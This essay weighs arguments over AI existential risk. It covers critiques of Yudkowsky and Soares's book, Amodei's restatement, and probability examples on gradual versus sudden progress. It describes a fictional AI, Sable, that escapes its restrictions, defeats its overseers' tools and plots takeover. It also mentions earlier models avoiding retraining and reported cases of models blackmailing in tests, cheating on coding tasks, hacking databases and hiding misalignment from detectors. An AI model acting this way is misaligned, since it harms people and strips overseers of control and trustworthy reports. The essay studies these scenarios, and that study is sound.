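Clara Collier replied in the comments that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been too strong. She still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. In the book's story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think overnight, and Sable works out how to escape its restrictions. She also objected that a superintelligent system wouldn't automatically be able to conquer the world. A takeover might require biological experiments that take a long time however clever the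 AI is, and it would depend on how people and other AIs responded. There could be a wide range of ability in which AI is better than human experts but still can't take over.

Other commenters thought she had made Sable sound more novel than it is. In the book, earlier models have had similar thoughts about avoiding retraining, and engineers have made the advances that let Sable act on those thoughts. One commenter partly agreed with her, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and stops its overseers' tools from working, so the story does contain a sudden change at the crucial moment.

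Part of the disagreement is about how certain the outcome is. Collier accepts that AI might kill everyone and says she would agree with a book arguing that the risk is unacceptably high. She objects to the claim that every available plan must fail.

The table compares the total probability of an AI takeover under sudden and gradual progress, using invented figures. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 20% chance of escaping its safeguards. If progress is sudden, a harmless generation comes first, and the next is certain to take over if it escapes. If progress is gradual, there are six generations, whose chances of taking over after an escape are 0%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

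| | Developers learn nothing between generations | Developers halve the chance of escape each time |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress | 20% | 10% |
| Gradual progress | 32% | 2% |

Gradual progress is much safer than a sudden jump if developers learn things from each generation of AI that help with the next. If they learn nothing useful, it's more dangerous, because there are more occasions for disaster. Harms is therefore right that gradual progress alone doesn't make people safe, but Collier is also right that a prediction of almost certain catastrophe needs some reason why lessons from weaker systems will fail to carry over.

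The evidence on this is mixed. According to a passage of the book that one commenter quotes, companies had trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. Developers can find and fix such a failure while the model is too weak to do much harm, but it also shows that a safeguard can work well in the cases its designers had in mind and fail in others. Anthropic's experiment with the model that learned to cheat also suggests this, because safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversation much more than its behaviour as an agent.

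Harms suggests one way that lessons from earlier AIs could stop applying without any jump in capability. An AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting to do so, and may never develop the habit. The first AI with a real chance might also be the first to plot seriously, so developers would have no earlier examples to study. He calls this a hard question and doesn't claim to know the answer. If it happened, the AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if progress on every benchmark had been smooth.

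## Whether the revisions and defences are sound

Harms suggests that an AI might start plotting only once it has a real chance of winning. If so, good behaviour in weaker models is little evidence about the danger. That may be true, but a critic who gets an answer like this to every awkward observation will wonder whether anything could change the theorist's mind. Defenders of the early expectations have answered their critics in four ways, each of which can be fair or evasive.

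### Four answers to a failed expectation

The simplest defence is that nobody made the claim. Yudkowsky used it when he told Barnett that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. This defence is fair if the old texts don't state that expectation, and otherwise it is an evasion.

The seed AI is a harder case. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reviews Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. One commenter on it recalls thinking, around 2018, that the really implausible idea was a seed AI improving itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. People now say that MIRI's model only didn't rule this out. Another commenter cites a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky took no firm position on speed and stressed being ready for the fastest plausible case. But in 2001 he had called an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely scenario, so this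 defence holds for the 2008 paper but not for his earlier writing. The first commenter adds that anyone who relied on MIRI's writing would have made bad predictions, at least as they understood it after long study. That complaint is fair even about texts that contain no false forecast.

Another answer is that the claim concerns superintelligence, not the systems that come before it. Omohundro can give this answer because he said in 2008 that the first systems might hold their goals only implicitly. Anyone who gives it should explain what changes between the earlier and later systems. The answer becomes evasive when a theorist cites current models as evidence if they behave badly but dismisses them if they behave well.

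Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something close to this. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models noisy evidence about their own motives, because developers trained them to sound friendly. But they also list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and write that these look just as their theory of alien drives predicts. It is reasonable to give hostile output somewhat more weight than friendly output, since it appears despite the training. But there is a limit to how much more, as the numbers further on show.

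Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, conclude that a theory whose predictions are only about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". "Untested" would be fairer, but they are right that a test is of little use if it can't happen until superintelligence arrives.

A defender can also admit that a claim was wrong but say that the conclusion has other support, as those who gave up the coherence argument and argued from long tasks instead did. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the standard case for risk, which includes three reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it would be economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and the pressures that coherence arguments describe may push systems further towards it. Suppose that each reason has an independent 50% chance of being enough by itself. The chance that at least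 one is enough is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Without the coherence arguments it is 75%, so the conclusion is still likely, though somewhat less so.

Losing a claim weakens an argument much more when the conclusion requires that claim than when it is one of several alternatives. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If one premise drops to 50%, that chance drops to 33%. The defender's confidence should fall in both cases. If it doesn't, either the defender never relied on the lost claim or the concession is only verbal.

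The remaining defence is that the expectation applies to a different kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, as Byrnes says of his brain-like systems. This is reasonable as long as he gives reasons to expect such systems and doesn't treat the progress of language models as a sign that they are near. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar problem. She says that by far the best reason to expect extremely advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI exists and keeps improving, yet on her reading they believe that studying it can teach us nothing. Harms denies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that they believe this. He says MIRI considers present research insufficient, not irrelevant, and points out that Yudkowsky and Soares call the researchers who study the insides of networks "heroes" in their book.

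### Endpoints and the path to them

When Yudkowsky granted that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4, he added that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. This is sometimes true. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would one day fly, because birds do. He got the path wrong, since his designs had wings like a bird's, and it took centuries for anybody to build a working aeroplane. But he was right about the endpoint, because his argument for it depended only on what physics allows. The same kind of argument works for superintelligence. Human brains show that intelligence is possible, and there's no good reason to think they are the best possible brains.

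But Leonardo could not have learned from watching birds how dangerous flying would be, because that depended on what people went on to do. Early aeroplanes were very dangerous, and air travel became safe because engineers spent decades investigating crashes and changing their designs. The claim that superintelligence is possible is like his forecast of flight, but the claim that it will kill everyone is more like a forecast of how safe flying would be.

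Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar objection to the story of Sable, an AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Even so, the company that built it does no real safety testing, no country has meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus finds this implausible because by then people would probably have lived through job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps AI-assisted terrorism, and public alarm could have led to new laws. Kraus adds that developers could also have used each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks, but Kraus says assessing so sweeping a claim would take another book.

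The book's title gives its authors a partial defence. They claim that everyone dies *if* somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, so a treaty that stopped the work would not refute them. They campaign for such a treaty, which makes sense only if events along the way can change the outcome. The defence doesn't cover Kraus's other possibility, that developers do build a superintelligence and have learned enough along the way to prevent catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues, like Collier, expect a period when AIs are hard to control but unable to take over the world, and people can still correct problems. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity.

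Uncertainty about the path should also limit how confident anyone is about the endpoint. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That leaves half a percent for every other possibility, including a treaty that holds, alignment methods that work, AI progress that stalls, and Roose dying earlier of something else. Someone who finds the path hard to predict needs a very strong argument to treat all these outcomes as so unlikely.

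A writer can accept the principle and still describe a path that readers can check. The Cold Takes blogger says the early commercial uses of AI are harder to predict, in some ways, than its longer-run consequences, but sets out a scenario anyway. In it, companies use AI for a growing number of lucrative but fairly ordinary jobs a few years before it transforms the world. The blogger warns that the details are very unlikely to be right, but readers can at least see whether events are going roughly that way.

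### A conclusion that outlived its premises

The broadest charge that Collier makes is that MIRI's conclusion stayed the same when trained networks replaced the hand-built systems it was first about. The book's chapter on why an AI would kill people, for example, answers five objections:

- Humans might be useful to it.
- They might trade with it.
- Some other variety of human might be useful to it.
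- Humans might make good pets.
- It might not care enough to kill anyone.

People had made all five by 2008, she says, so the chapter takes nothing from what researchers have learned since.

She also thinks, much as Carlsmith does, that training on human writing could count against the old conclusion. A chatbot that flatters its users into dependency does so because flattery keeps people engaged and makes money.

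Harms disputes part of Collier's history. She says Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. Harms remembers the argument as being that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to write a process that would arrive at them. His version doesn't depend on a sudden change, but it makes Collier's question more pressing. Developers of language models skipped writing values by hand, so if that was the main difficulty, skipping it should have made some difference.

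The best reply to Collier is that independent arguments can share a conclusion. Suppose an inspector says a bridge is unsafe because its steel is weak. He then learns that the bridge is concrete, and says it is unsafe because its foundations are poor. He could be right, since his mistake about the steel has no bearing on the foundations. But the owner would want the foundations surveyed before closing the bridge, and might ask why the inspector hadn't mentioned them earlier.

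People who work on trained networks every day, and who don't rely on MIRI's early premises, also worry that nobody understands these systems well enough to control them. This gives MIRI's view some independent support, but not fully independent, because many of these people came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. They also tend to conclude only that the risk is serious. The newer arguments are therefore a good reply to Collier's charge as far as serious risk is concerned, but they don't support near-certain extinction, which is the part of the old conclusion she objects to most.

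### How far good behaviour should change a mind

A worked example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose someone gives the claim "alignment is very hard" (H) a probability of 60%, and then sees that language models mostly behave well (E). By Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose someone starts with a 60% probability that alignment is very hard, and that good behaviour had a probability of 0.9 if it is not. If good behaviour had a probability of 0.5 on the pessimistic view, the 60% falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36), or about 45%. If it had a probability of 0.85, the 60% falls only to 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.36), or about 59%. Both sides can agree on the starting point, the observation and the 0.9, so the dispute is over how likely good behaviour was if alignment is very hard.

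That number also determines how much bad behaviour would have counted as evidence, because the probabilities of good and bad behaviour have to add up to 1.

| Chance of good behaviour if alignment is very hard | Belief after good behaviour | Belief after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.85 | 59% | 69% |

Taking 59% from one row and 88% from the other isn't valid. Carlsmith's complaint about one-sided evidence applies here, and also to Yudkowsky and Soares's six examples. The actual record is mostly good behaviour with occasional serious incidents, and each side should say how likely it considered that mixture.

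Few people wrote such a number down in advance, and the early texts suggest different ones. The stories about wishes and enchanted brooms suggest that machines would go wrong on simple requests from the start, which fits a low number. The argument from human evolution and Soares's sharp left turn suggest that good behaviour would last until a system became very capable, which fits a high one. Yudkowsky and Soares published those arguments by 2022, before GPT-4, so the high number isn't simply an excuse they invented afterwards.

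Yudkowsky came close to giving a figure in a 2023 interview, when he put more than half of his probability on GPT-5 not ending the world. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it has not ended the world. But "more than half" could mean 55% or 99%, so the outcome hardly tests his forecast.

Barnett and colleagues assume a low number. They say that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. They argue that suspecting a friendly AI of hiding its motives is like suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies of trying to poison the office. The comparison depends on how much we already know about colleagues, who are human and have a long record of sharing food safely. We have no such record for machines that are more capable than people. Still, the comparison illustrates a real problem with saying that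 most possible motives for kindness are bad, because that argument would work against anybody.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* is an example of better practice. It revises probabilities its writer had published earlier, including one for the idea that greater intelligence brings moral goodness. Over the past year, AI systems became more intelligent and still did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. The writer lowers the estimate a little and calls the evidence fairly weak. The two decimal places are hard to take seriously, but readers can see why the estimate changed and by how much.

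### What the early writers have conceded

Yudkowsky's clearest concession is about neural networks. In 2008 his list of dubious ways to build an AI included running the best available neural network algorithms on powerful computers. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected developers to reach general AI just by stacking more layers of transformers, the network design behind language models. GPT-4 had already gone past the point where he had thought that approach would stop. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

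Some of his defenders think this concedes too much. One says that Yudkowsky and most people on LessWrong were wrong only about the timing. Another reads his old posts as saying that it is hard and inefficient to build something you don't understand, which fits the vast amounts of data and computing power that training requires. The second reading has some merit, but neither defence makes the mistake unimportant. A research institute that, in 2008, had expected trained networks would probably have spent the next decade on different problems.

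The mistake about networks and the surprise of GPT-4, which Bensinger shared, don't seem to have made Yudkowsky more hopeful. Kraus describes his pessimism as stable since April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced in an ostensible April Fool's post that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity".

That isn't necessarily unreasonable, because a failed prediction can be bad news. Yudkowsky already thought the rise of networks that nobody can read was bad news, and high ability sooner than expected leaves less time to prepare. In a 2023 talk, he guessed that zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer stood between the AI of the time and something smarter than humanity. But the good and bad news would have to cancel out almost exactly to leave him where he started, and he hasn't published estimates that show they do.

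Others have changed their views in public. Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he has since moved towards Yudkowsky and now puts the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40%. The review's author also agreed to delete a section after readers objected that it attacked a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's.

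### The case for risk on other premises

Several writers now argue that AI is dangerous without using the early premises. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark bases his fear on what he sees in current models, such as situational awareness, a model's apparent grasp of its own circumstances. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether a model is truly conscious, and he treats the behaviour as a symptom of something very complicated inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) starts by noting that the largest technology companies say they want to build AI that outperforms people and are spending enormous sums on it. It adds that developers can only grow and shape these systems, and hope that the shaping holds.

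The fullest restatement comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), asks what a government should worry about if a "country of geniuses" appeared in a data centre, with millions of AI workers more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He rejects the view that such systems would be safe because developers train them to follow instructions. He also rejects the older argument for catastrophe, which he sets out roughly as follows:

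1. Developers train a model on a great variety of tasks.
2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them.
3. The model learns this as a general lesson.
4. It then seeks power in the real world, at people's expense.

Amodei says this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. Whether a model learns the general lesson depends on how training generalises, and he says attempts to predict this from first principles have repeatedly failed. The argument also assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and chooses its actions only by their results. He favours the persona account instead, citing research at Anthropic. He adds that post-training can teach a model how to go about a task, so it needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

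His own argument assumes much less. Models develop strange and unwanted behaviour for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, they could go from harming individuals to threatening everyone. His examples are deliberately odd. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players. It might even seek power because it has taken on the character of someone who enjoys power, without calculating that power would be useful.

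An example shows how this argument differs from the older one, though its numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose each new model picks up 20 unwanted tendencies. One in twenty of them is coherent and persistent, one in fifty of those is catastrophic, and testing misses half of the catastrophic ones. The chance of disaster is then about 1% per model and 39% over 50 models. If testing missed only one in twenty, the chance would be 0.1% per model and about 5% over 50. The risk can therefore be high without being inevitable, and it depends on quantities that developers can partly measure and reduce.

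The example treats the models' failures as independent. Amodei doubts this because companies use similar training methods, so their models could fail in the same way at the same time. He makes this point in reply to people who hope that many AIs would keep each other in check, as people do. He is also unconvinced by critics who say that researchers produce misbehaviour by luring models into it with artificial tests. He argues that real training might contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards.

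He still accepts parts of the early picture. He thinks AI may be one or two years from building its own successors without human help, a form of recursive self-improvement, although he expects it to come from smooth progress. He also thinks hidden problems are especially likely to appear when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do many new things, including deceive their overseers. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's gap between "before" and "after".

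One weakness of his version is that it is even harder to refute than MIRI's, because he says he doesn't need a specific story of how things go wrong. But he does offer something to check. He thinks a feasible goal for 2026 is to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants the model to have. If developers repeatedly failed at that, or succeeded easily with much more capable models, his estimate of the risk ought to change.

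The evidence that models inherit human characters may also become less relevant. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that current models no longer just imitate people, and the AI Frontiers essay made the same point about reinforcement learning. Another commenter worries that Anthropic's methods for detecting a misaligned model rely on the model being unable to hide its misalignment, and thinks the company's own reports give less reason for confidence with each generation. Amodei accepts that test results are much less certain when models can recognise tests. He also runs a company that sells these models, and most of the remedies he proposes are things Anthropic already does or supports, so his optimism that they can work needs outside checks as much as MIRI's pessimism does.
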